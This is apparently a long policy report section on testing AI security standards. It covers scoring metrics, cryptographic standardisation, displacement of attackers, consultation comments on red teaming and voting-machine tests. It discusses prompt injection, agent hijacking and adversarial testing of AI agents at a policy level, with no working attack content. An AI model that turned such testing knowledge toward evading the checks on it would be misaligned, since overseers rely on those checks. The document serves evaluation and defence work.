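Reading a document and scoring its faults takes less work than mounting an attack. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) does this for three sets of guidance: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Using an audit method adapted from Stevens and colleagues, five researchers went through each document line by line and found 136 concerns in all. Four industry experts checked some of them.

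The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two to get a risk score. They also placed each concern in one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extremely high. From these ratings they calculated a "compliance-security gap",

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{concerns rated high or extremely high}}{\text{all concerns found}}\times 100\%.$$

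| Document | Concerns | Average risk score | Published gap | Gap recalculated from the paper's risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 69.23% | 63% (49 of 78) |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80.00% | 63% (19 of 30) |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75.00% | 61% (17 of 28) |

Madhavan and colleagues write that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but their formula instead gives the share of discovered faults that they considered serious. A document with one serious fault and no others would have a gap of 100%, while one with 500 medium faults would have a gap of zero.

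The published figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The paper's counts of high and extremely high concerns in each document would put all three gaps between 61% and 63%, too close for a meaningful ranking. The discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%. The researchers may have used slightly different versions of their data or risk levels.

Another of their measures, the "attack vector potential index", is supposed to show how exposed a document leaves its users to attack. For each root cause, it multiplies that cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and then adds up the products. If the average risk score is similar for every root cause, this is roughly the sum of the squared shares. ALTAI's 28 concerns split into 19, 5 and 4, which gives

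$$\left(\tfrac{19}{28}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{4}{28}\right)^2\approx 0.51,$$

exactly the published index. The same calculation reproduces the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the UK toolkit. The index therefore measures how unevenly the faults are spread over the root causes. If ALTAI had 19 faults of each of the four kinds, 76 in all, its index would fall to 0.25 and it would look safer.

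The average "root cause vulnerability score" has a similar problem. Each root cause's score is its share of the total risk, so the scores always add up to 1, and their average depends only on the number of root causes. ALTAI scored 0.33 because its concerns fell into three of the four root cause categories, while the other two documents had concerns in all four and scored 0.25. The abstract nevertheless presents ALTAI's score as a critical weakness.

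The main weakness is that the researchers assign the scores themselves, which better formulas would not change. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that this is subjective and could introduce bias. With so few concerns to score, rating two of the UK toolkit's serious ones as medium would have lowered its published gap from 80% to 73%, below ALTAI's. The researchers agreed closely on which passages were a problem (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.84 and 0.90), but people with similar training can agree and still misjudge how likely an attack is.

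The useful result is the list of passages, which includes NIST's undefined "acceptable limits" and the UK toolkit's call for "appropriate" technical measures against bias. Madhavan and colleagues say that the documents were not written as strict security standards, although many organisations use them that way. A committee could take each of these phrases, build the cheapest product that satisfies it and see whether anyone can break the product, which would replace an estimated risk score with a demonstration.

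### How cryptographers attack drafts

Cryptographers have the longest experience of attacking designs before people rely on them, though they learned part of it from designs that were broken after release. Early versions of TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites, mostly went through a cycle in which engineers released a version, researchers broke it and the engineers patched it (Paterson and van der Merwe, *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, 2016).

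Before publishing TLS 1.3 in August 2018, the Internet Engineering Task Force worked with researchers who analysed its drafts. In 2016, Cremers and colleagues modelled a draft in software that searches for attacks on protocols. They found that a proposed extension would have let an attacker impersonate a user who proved their identity partway through a connection. The engineers fixed the problem before anyone depended on the design.

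In 2019, Drucker and Gueron described an attack on TLS 1.3 that the analysis had missed, in which a device that shares a secret key with a partner could end up connected to itself. Security proofs apply only to the uses they describe, and the earlier proofs had not covered that arrangement.

NIST went further by making public attacks part of its selection process. In 2016 it asked for algorithms that would withstand quantum computers, then published the candidates so that anyone could try to break them. Several were insecure. One of them, SIKE, was broken in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. NIST published the first finished standards from this competition in 2024.

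HAWK was a candidate in a later round of the same effort, a 2022 call for more digital signature schemes. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on it that one of its researchers had developed with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

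The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would have required doubling the keys, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

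Reviewers had come close to this attack. Earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody had established whether that was possible. The Anthropic researcher was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. This new kind of attacker broke HAWK in days, so the previous two years without a successful attack had shown only that the reviewers could not break it.

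A government that sponsors an AI standard could afford that price. Anthropic expects AI review of specifications to become a powerful tool in developing cryptographic standards. For an AI standard, a committee could have several models propose insecure designs that appear to comply, then have people check whether they do.

NIST's process also gives people somewhere to report an attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list when it published in July. Stevens and colleagues found no clearly defined process for reporting flaws in the compliance standards they audited, although they eventually got one change made to the payment card standard. A committee writing an AI standard could offer a permanent address for such reports, since people may find flaws after the public comment period closes.

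An algorithm is much harder to repair once it is in use. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms that internet services now rely on. Such flaws belong to an algorithm's design, so they had been there all along. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency calls the discovery new and "valid".

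The two companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, but other organisations will take longer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that a US government memo from June gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. HAWK's designers, by contrast, could withdraw it in a day because nobody was using it.

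The companies have not published their methods, whereas NIST's competition was open. They justify looking for such flaws by saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but outsiders can't examine these attempts. Secrecy is defensible while millions of systems still use the affected algorithms. The search itself is also controversial. The US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, *The New York Times* reported, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

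Researchers also continue to attack post-quantum standards after they are finished. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. At the standards' key sizes, it would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel could judge this clearly because cryptographers can estimate how much work an attack takes.

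### Where the analogy fails

Cryptographers define their goals mathematically. For a digital signature, the attacker receives the public key $pk$ and may ask the owner to sign any messages $m_1,\dots,m_q$. The attacker wins by producing a new message $m^*$ with a signature $\sigma^*$ that passes the standard check. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(pk,m^*,\sigma^*)=1\ \text{ and }\ m^*\notin\{m_1,\dots,m_q\}\right]$$

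is negligibly small. Anyone can check a forgery by running the verification program, and the designers cannot argue that the attacker misunderstood what they meant.

No such program exists for "filter malicious instructions". The committee and the attacker would have to agree on whether an instruction was malicious, which depends on who sent it and what the customer wanted. Annotators in the ARIA pilot sometimes could not tell whether an application had violated its guardrails, even with tasks as simple as avoiding spoilers.

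Checking an attack can be slow in cryptography too. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm of its kind. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. A committee that invites attacks on an AI standard should therefore ask for working demonstrations wherever it can.

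A cryptographic standard prescribes the algorithm in detail, so an attack on the algorithm affects every correct implementation. AI standards usually leave the design to the supplier. An attack on one compliant agent may therefore not work on another, and reviewers have to search through possible designs as well as possible attacks. Prescribing a single design would make the search easier, but every product would then have the same weaknesses, and the design would quickly become outdated.

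AI security also has no unit like the number of steps needed to recover a key. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, argues that there is "No Security Meter for AI". A committee can therefore show that $W$ is high by breaking a compliant design, but it cannot calculate how low $W$ is after a revision.

Some AI requirements can come close to the cryptographic model. Testers can read a log to determine whether an agent sent a planted record to an unapproved address, so a committee could publish a clause prohibiting this with a reference design and offer a prize for breaking it. For a clause about harmful advice or appropriate safeguards, the committee would first have to appoint judges and give them written examples of failures. If the judges still disagree on those examples, the clause is not ready for a public contest.

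## Measuring a standard's effect when attackers respond to it

Even a standard that survives attacks on its text may do little good once firms adopt it. To measure its effect, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the standard. Economists have well-tested methods for this, but the usual comparisons assume that a standard affects only the firms that adopt it. Attackers choose their targets, so a standard can also affect firms that don't adopt it.

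### From committee to goal

In the January 2026 report for NIST, Lane follows a standard through five stages. For a standard on email agents, these might be:

- Inputs: the experts' time, existing research and earlier standards.
- Activities: the committee's drafting, consultation and voting.
- Outputs: the published standard.
- Outcomes: suppliers adopt the standard, and laboratories begin to test against it.
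- Goals: customers have good reason to trust the agents, and suppliers innovate faster at lower cost.

Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the standard (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate it, often from a comparison group. If complaints about adopters' agents fall from 100 to 70 while complaints about non-adopters' similar agents fall from 100 to 80, the standard's estimated effect is 10 fewer complaints, not 30.

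Lane treats adoption as the main outcome, because a standard that nobody uses can't achieve anything. An evaluator could estimate adoption from purchases, downloads, citations and surveys. Lane also recommends collecting data before the standard takes effect, and warns that the final goals may take years to achieve. Investments in agricultural research, for example, most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off.

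Lane's running example is data integration, such as working out whether records from a hospital and an insurer belong to the same patient. Typing errors and incompatible formats cause many of the mistakes, and neither changes in response to a standard. Lane mentions financial crime and fraud in passing, and discusses security standards as a way to protect confidential records, but does not consider attackers who respond to a standard. In an earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024), Lane used much the same example and measured each outcome by the adoption rate. Lane explicitly presents the 2026 report as a starting point for discussion, so later work could add attackers.

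### How attackers distort the comparison

Firms that volunteer for a standard may differ from those that don't. Lane therefore suggests that it is often better to compare changes than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the numbers of breaches before and after adoption, the estimated effect is

$$(Y_1^{\text{adopters}}-Y_0^{\text{adopters}})-(Y_1^{\text{others}}-Y_0^{\text{others}}).$$

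Subtracting removes any fixed difference between the groups. The method still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the standard, and that the standard does not affect the second group.

Suppose two groups of 100 firms each suffer 20 breaches a year, and one group adopts a security standard. The table shows two ways attackers might respond.

| | Before | After, if attackers move to the other group | After, if attackers give up on both groups |
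|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches at adopters | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Breaches at other firms | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Breaches prevented, by difference-in-differences | | 20 | 0 |
| Breaches actually prevented | | 0 | 16 |

When attackers move from adopters to non-adopters, the method counts each displaced breach twice, once as a reduction among adopters and once as evidence that breaches would have increased without the standard. If attackers can't tell who has the protection, they may attack everyone less. Both groups then improve together, and the method shows no effect.

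Both cases follow from one formula. Let $D$ be the number of breaches that adopters avoid, and let $s$ be the share of these that reappears at other firms. With groups of equal size and no other changes,

$$\text{estimate}=(1+s)D,\qquad \text{true reduction}=(1-s)D.$$

In the first case $D=10$ and $s=1$. In the second, $D=8$ and $s=-1$, because the other firms gain as much as the adopters do.

An evaluator can't determine $s$ from the four breach counts alone. Breaches could also fall to 10 among adopters and rise to 30 among other firms in a year when attacks increased everywhere. In that case, both groups might have had 30 breaches without the standard, so the standard would have prevented 20. To distinguish displacement from a general increase in attacks, the evaluator needs more evidence, such as breach counts from a third group of firms that displaced attackers would not turn to.

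### Hidden and visible car trackers

The classic evidence that hidden protection helps everyone is Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), which studies LoJack, a small radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so American thieves could not avoid the protected cars.

Car theft fell sharply in the cities where LoJack became available, while other crime hardly changed. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, every three transmitters installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. LoJack owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit. To measure that benefit, an evaluator would have needed to compare places with and without LoJack. Comparing cars within one city would have missed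 nearly all of it, because thieves were as likely to steal a car with a transmitter as one without.

The same device, LoJack, had a different effect in Mexico. Ford installed it in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated from insurers' records that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars. There were 119 fewer thefts a year, but thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year in states without LoJack, so the net reduction was 97. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts one change from the other, would have put the reduction at 141.

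Thieves moved to the same models in other states, and there was no clear sign that they moved to other models nearby. Gonzalez-Navarro infers that much of the theft served a market for particular models, such as the trade in parts. Attackers of AI products may likewise move to a similar agent at a firm in another country, and an evaluator who looks for displacement only among neighbouring firms could miss this.

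Because of the displacement, Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for local trends, instead of using difference-in-differences. This works if nothing else changed the trend at the same time. That would be a bold assumption for AI agents, since a new model can change both the attacks and the defences within months.

Displacement is hard to measure even with detailed records. In an earlier version of the article, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the averted thefts, but the published estimate is about a fifth. The earlier version found no significant change in distant states, so they might serve as the third group that the two-group comparison lacks.

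### Security by law

A compulsory standard reduces self-selection. Since 1999, Dutch law has required burglary-resistant windows and doors in all new homes, so a home's security depended on when it was built rather than on how worried its owner was (VoxEU). Vollaard and van Ours (2011) found in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime* that the rule cut the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, a reduction of 26%.

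The rule had no significant effect on attempted burglaries, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Regulation of Built-In Home Security (Netherlands)*. Burglars may have tried about as often but failed more often. The working-paper version of *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime* suggests that burglars also avoided older homes right next to new ones, but its results were inconclusive about whether the rule left older homes in general worse off.

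A law that covers every new product also leaves attackers fewer unprotected targets as old products disappear. The EU made electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key, compulsory in all new cars. *The engine immobiliser* estimates that the device cut car theft by about 40%, after counting thefts that shifted to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700.

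These results also mean a pilot may not predict what happens once everyone adopts a standard. If all 200 firms in the earlier example adopted it, attackers could no longer move to unprotected firms, and breaches might fall to 20. Attackers might instead put more effort into defeating the standard's safeguards, which was not worthwhile when half the firms lacked them.

### What is known about Cyber Essentials

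Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that use five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt updates. Organisations assess themselves and a certification body checks their answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The scheme is designed to stop common attacks that need little skill and is not designed to stop advanced ones.

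For DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), consultants working for the British technology department surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and a comparison group of 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They did not measure impact by counting successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may hide them. Most of the results are therefore opinions. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence.

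The best-known evidence comes from insurance. In 2022 data, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The UK government has since cited 92%, a figure it described in a press release as "proving it works".

The lower rate of claims among certificate holders is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the scheme caused the difference. Certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. About three-quarters of holders had taken precautions beyond the five controls, and holders thought it highly likely that they would have used the controls without a certificate. Careful organisations like these would probably make fewer claims anyway. Size might bias the comparison in the other direction, because large firms may attract more attacks and the scheme has certified 31%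 of large private businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff.

Self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If certification did nothing, uncertified organisations would have to be five times as likely to claim for other reasons to produce the 80% figure, and 12.5 times to produce the 92% figure. Certification may well explain part of the difference, but measuring how much would require comparing organisations of similar size, industry and previous security.

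The press release says that certified organisations made 92% fewer claims, whereas UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said in her October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that they were 92% less likely to make one. Only Clark's wording clearly describes a rate. If the press release compares raw counts, certified organisations could have made fewer claims simply because fewer of the insured organisations were certified than uncertified.

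In the same speech, Clark said that organisations which require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers have fewer incidents through them. The evaluation published that day gives this little support. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, while 35% had not and 57% found it too hard to tell. Stronger evidence comes from St James's Place, which requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its partner network and reports about 80% fewer incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Because the requirement covers the whole network, the result depends less on which partners would have volunteered for certification. But it is the company's own before-and-after figure, published by the organisation that runs the scheme, and incidents might have fallen for other reasons.

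None of these figures shows whether attackers moved elsewhere. The Record reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in February 2024. With so few adopters, displacement is almost impossible to detect. Suppose 100,000 firms suffer 20 breaches per 100 firms each year, and 1,000 of them adopt a standard that halves their rate. They avoid 100 breaches. If attackers carry out 100 more breaches against the other 99,000 firms instead, the rate there rises only to about 20.1 per 100. An evaluator would conclude, almost correctly, that certification halves a firm's risk. Multiplying that benefit by the number of certificates would suggest that the country had avoided about 100 breaches, although the national total had not changed.

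Whether blocking attacks at certified firms sends more attacks to uncertified ones depends on what limits the attackers. A program that tries every address on the internet attacks the uncertified firms anyway, so blocking it at one firm doesn't add to the attacks on the others. A gang that can negotiate only a few ransoms at a time will probably attack another firm if a certified one blocks it.

### Common Criteria and later vulnerabilities

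Researchers studying Common Criteria have mostly looked at flaws in products, not harm to customers. In *sec-certs* (2024), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues used software to match certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities in certified products. This could help a committee choose what to require, but it can't establish what certification itself achieves, because the comparison was only among certified products.

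Self-selection affects these data too, since a developer who pays for a demanding evaluation may already write better software. But researchers have more reason to examine a chip used in millions of passports than an obscure one, so a widely used product may have more published flaws just because more people looked. A single flaw can also count against dozens of certificates, as happened with Infineon's chips. A better study would track similar products, only some of which are later certified, before and after certification, and estimate how hard outsiders had searched each one for flaws.

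### When to include an attacker

An impact evaluation needs to include an attacker if someone would gain by getting around the standard, as is the case for most standards on security, misuse and fraud. For example, if a standard makes chatbots refuse to write phishing emails, criminals may move to a model whose developer has not adopted the standard. Adopters would record a large improvement even if just as many phishing emails reached the public.

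Evaluations of terminology and documentation standards mostly don't need to account for attackers' responses, because nobody gains anything by getting around a definition. But a documentation standard that makes suppliers publish their safeguards could help attackers find products that lack them, much as Ford's advertising helped thieves in Mexico find unprotected cars. For most of these standards, the main difficulties are self-selection and separating the effect of one standard from those of others.

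Whether a standard should be tested against an attacker can depend on its use. A standard for matching records doesn't need such a test when a hospital uses it to correct misspelt names. If a welfare office uses it to detect people who claim twice, some claimants will learn which differences between two applications prevent a match. Lane's appendix suggests better data integration as a way to reduce fraud in food assistance, so even the report's main example could include an attacker.

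For a security standard, the evaluator would need several kinds of data that adoption figures don't provide:

- Attempted and successful attacks, recorded separately and from well before publication, at both adopters and other firms. The Dutch burglary figures show why both matter.
- Losses of every kind, including those the standard does not cover, because attackers may change their method instead of their target.
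- The date each firm adopted the standard, and whether attackers could tell that it had.
- The size, industry and earlier security of each firm, to allow for self-selection.
- The same information for firms that displaced attackers are unlikely to reach.

Insurers hold some of this data, and a government could make sharing it in anonymous form a condition of a certification scheme. The government could also measure displacement directly by varying how many firms in each industry get help to adopt the standard. It would randomly assign each industry a share of either 20% or 80%, then choose the firms at random. If firms without help suffer more breaches in the 80% industries than in the 20% industries, attackers are probably moving to them. If they suffer fewer, the standard is probably protecting them as well. The industries would have to be different enough that attackers do not move from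 one to another.

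## What public consultations have argued

Companies, trade associations and researchers have written to NIST about how to test AI. They argue less about whether attack tests are useful than about who should have to run them, how specifically a standard should prescribe them and what else deserves funding. Some comments concern NIST's testing outline, the Cyber AI Profile and AI 800-2. Others respond to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which received replies in March. NIST said it might also release the comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft, but none appear to have been public by early December.

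### Moving attack tests out of the appendix

NIST's 2025 outline put specific testing methods, including adversarial ones, in an appendix, and NIST asked reviewers whether to handle them differently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the main American business lobby, replied that adversarial evaluation should be "a foundational component rather than an optional appendix", because it can uncover weaknesses that conventional methods miss.

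TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, made almost the same request on the same day. Both organisations asked for "persona-based" red teaming, in which testers play a particular kind of user or attacker. Both also wanted guidance on purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together so the defenders can check their fixes as they go. Each of the Chamber's eight recommendations has a counterpart in TechNet's longer letter, and both letters contain phrases such as "triage findings" and "respond proportionally". They probably worked from a common text, or one borrowed from the other. This is common in lobbying and doesn't make their argument wrong, but NIST shouldn't count the letters as two independent judgements.

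TechNet wanted attack testing to be compulsory only for high-risk systems, while the Chamber set no such limit. Read literally, the Chamber's proposal would require a company to hire attackers even to test a low-risk program, such as one that suggests lunch menus. A standard could instead require every organisation to write down who might attack its system and what they would gain, and require an attack test only if the threat is serious enough. The menu company would still have to consider possible attackers, but could do so in ten minutes.

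Both organisations also asked NIST to separate the evaluator's intent from the system's threat model. TechNet explained that an evaluator may want to confirm that a system meets its stated requirements or to discover unknown flaws, and suggested recording the intent and method for each threat. For the email agent, this record might show that the company had replayed known attacks hidden in attachments but never looked for new ones. This may be the most useful idea in either letter, because it would expose gaps in a test plan even if NIST left every attack method in the appendix.

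TechNet gives a quite demanding example of an attack test, in which a simulator learns by trial and error how to defeat an autonomous system while the system learns to counter it. This attacker is adaptive, but it can find only the weaknesses its simulator can represent.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, responded to the same outline. It mainly asked for separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, and didn't ask for red teaming to be central to the outline. It contrasted these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose tests are fairly easy to specify because its inputs and outputs are narrow. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, so developers rely more on threat modelling to decide what to test.

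The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish testing during development from testing for conformity assessment. The Chamber's proposal needs that distinction because a developer can learn a lot from an attack test that has no pass mark, but a certifier has to know in advance what counts as failing. If NIST moved attack testing into the main text without saying which purpose it served, suppliers might present a development test as certification.

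The Forum also asked for more on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This is a sensible way to judge misuse, because getting past a chatbot's safeguards matters less if the chatbot gives a criminal nothing that a search engine would not. It is less helpful for agent hijacking, because the victim is the agent's own user and the agent itself gives the attacker a new way in.

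### Who would gain from a requirement

Some of the strongest supporters of adversarial testing are companies that sell it. In its *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), HackerOne asked NIST to add bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report, to the draft profile. HackerOne disclosed in the letter that it runs bug bounties and offers penetration tests and AI red teaming. It welcomed the draft's coverage of red teaming and of channels for reporting flaws, both of which it had recommended in March 2025.

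HackerOne argues that a bounty keeps people testing the product while customers use it, and brings in researchers who think differently from the company's own testers. A bounty can find a flaw months after a red team has finished. But the amount of effort people put into attacking the product isn't known. If nobody reports a flaw for a year, a hundred experts may have tried and failed, or nobody may have looked. A year without reports is therefore poor support for a security claim unless the company can show how much effort people made.

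The Hacking Policy Council has a similar interest. Its comments on the 2023 US executive order on AI concentrated on testing and red teaming, which it said many of its members were deeply involved in. Hugging Face (2025) has a different interest, as a host of more than two million public AI models. It suggested trying out NIST's framework on existing platforms, including its own.

Hugging Face also focused less on attackers. It argued that organisations should use adversarial stress tests alongside benchmarks, exploratory testing and studies of systems in use, and that NIST should explain how to combine them. It recommended bug bounties and other ways for outsiders to report problems, and wanted criteria for retiring benchmarks once models score close to the maximum.

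The companies that would be tested also have an interest, usually in lighter requirements. TechNet's support for compulsory attack tests is therefore somewhat more persuasive, since many of its members would have to pay for them, although others sell cybersecurity.

CAISI and academic researchers, who don't sell red-team services to the companies concerned, have also found that adaptive attackers break systems that pass fixed tests, which supports the case for attack testing. But a commercial interest is a good reason to be careful about who does the testing. In September 2026 executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, hold less power than the AI companies they assess and may have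 conflicts of interest. A standard that requires an outside attack test should therefore require the report to state who paid, who chose the testers and who could stop them from publishing.

### Whether the methods are too immature

NIST kept attack methods in an appendix because it considered testing methods too changeable, and some too immature, to prescribe. In the outline, NIST added that evaluators cannot turn every objective into a testable criterion, and that complex systems involve more combinations of components and situations than anyone has time to test.

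Computing researchers from CRA (2026) told NIST that current security models are inadequate for autonomous agents. According to NPR, AI companies and outside evaluators both think the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that evaluation results often reveal little about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation at each step.

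When NIST asked about agents, TechNet (2026) warned that rules could lock in security practices before anyone had found the best techniques. It pointed to aviation, where regulators replaced uniform restrictions with rules based on operational risk and demonstrated safety. It wanted NIST to take the same approach to agents by setting outcomes, such as preventing unauthorized tool use, and letting developers choose how to achieve them.

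This is a convincing case against writing a fixed list of attacks into a standard, because the list would be out of date before most products reached a laboratory. It is a much weaker case against requiring an attack test, because a standard can require testers to name the attacker, fix the budget, adapt their methods and report what they tried, and these requirements still apply when someone invents a new attack.

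Rules about outcomes make attack tests more necessary. If a developer may use any defence it likes, an assessor can't just check for a particular one, so someone has to test whether the outcome holds. TechNet's examples of measurable outcomes include robustness against prompt injection, which nobody can measure without attempting injections. In the same letter, TechNet recommends periodic adversarial exercises, along with tests for known weaknesses and continuous monitoring, and wants evaluators to test whole agents under realistic attack.

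Benchmarks are immature too. Mallen and Reuel were discussing AI evaluation generally, and NIST introduced AI 800-2 by saying that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST still published detailed draft guidance on benchmarks. If the field is mature enough for that, NIST could write equally provisional guidance on attack tests and revise it as people learn more.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) told NIST that prompt injection was still unsolved. It asked for adversarial testing in highly realistic environments and for repeatable ways to measure how well agents resist attacks. These aims conflict somewhat, because a realistic email system changes from day to day, while a repeatable measurement requires it to stay the same. Testers could keep a frozen copy of the system for comparing products and use an up-to-date one to look for new attacks. They would have to report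 the two results separately, since only the frozen copy allows a fair comparison.

Part of the dispute is about the definition of "red teaming", a term NIST objects that people use inconsistently. In its own ARIA pilot, NIST defined it as adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers, which would exclude both TechNet's learning simulator and OpenAI's GPT-Red. Spring and Bawa's definition, in their post for the US cybersecurity agency, excludes tests by a developer's own staff. An automated attacker run by a developer's employees might find more flaws than most red teams do, but it would not count as red teaming under either definition.

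Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, responded to the 2023 executive order by asking NIST to define auditing, evaluation, benchmarking and red teaming separately. Separate definitions would help, but a drafting committee can also avoid the term "red teaming" by describing the test itself, as in "Two outsiders and an automated attacker tried for ten days to obtain a customer's record."

### Repeatability, and a dispute over voting machines

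The Box Commons, a small group that works on standards for AI behaviour, argues in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that a developer can tolerate some ambiguity in its own tests, but an organisation issuing credentials can't. It says certification needs results that others can reproduce under attack, thresholds for passing and failing, secure records of the evidence, and independent evaluators. Agents make these requirements harder to meet because their flaws are less reliably reproducible than those of ordinary software, and a developer may struggle to confirm that a repair has worked.

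American election officials had much the same argument nearly 20 years ago. The US Election Assistance Commission publishes voluntary guidelines for voting machines, and accredited laboratories test machines against them. In August 2007 an advisory committee that worked with NIST sent the commission a new draft that proposed open-ended vulnerability testing, in which security experts would look for ways to defeat a machine without following a fixed script. Some commenters objected that the cost would be hard to predict and that the result would depend on the testers, so two laboratories could disagree about the same machine.

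The commission did not adopt the draft as written. It approved a narrower update of its older guidelines in 2015 and a full rewrite, version 2.0, in 2021. The objections were one cause of the delay, but for about four of those years the commission also had too few members to vote.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had University of California researchers examine voting machines that the state had already approved. The red teams had only a few weeks, but they found ways to compromise the systems of all three manufacturers they tested: Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. In August Bowen withdrew the systems' approval and reapproved them with new security conditions.

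Critics replied that the researchers had technical information and ample time with the machines, and faced none of the safeguards of a real polling station. This was a fair complaint about the threat model, because a voter normally would not have such access, though a dishonest election worker might. The state could have answered it by running a second test with less access. The flaws were still real, and anyone with the same access could check them.

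A short calculation shows how far the repeatability objection goes. Suppose a voting machine has a serious flaw, and any competent laboratory has a 70% chance of finding it. Two laboratories working independently will disagree with probability

$$2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%.$$

Testers can miss a flaw, so some machines pass when they should fail. But a machine that fails does have the flaw, as long as the laboratory records the attack and someone else confirms it. Its manufacturer could still reasonably feel aggrieved if a rival's equally flawed machine passes elsewhere.

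Undeserved passes are a serious problem if the manufacturer chooses the laboratory. If a flawed machine has a 30% chance of passing at any one laboratory, a manufacturer that tries three and publishes only the best result raises that chance to $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. If it must publish all three results, there is a 97% chance that at least one will expose the flaw. A standard could therefore require manufacturers to register each attack test before it begins and disclose the outcome.

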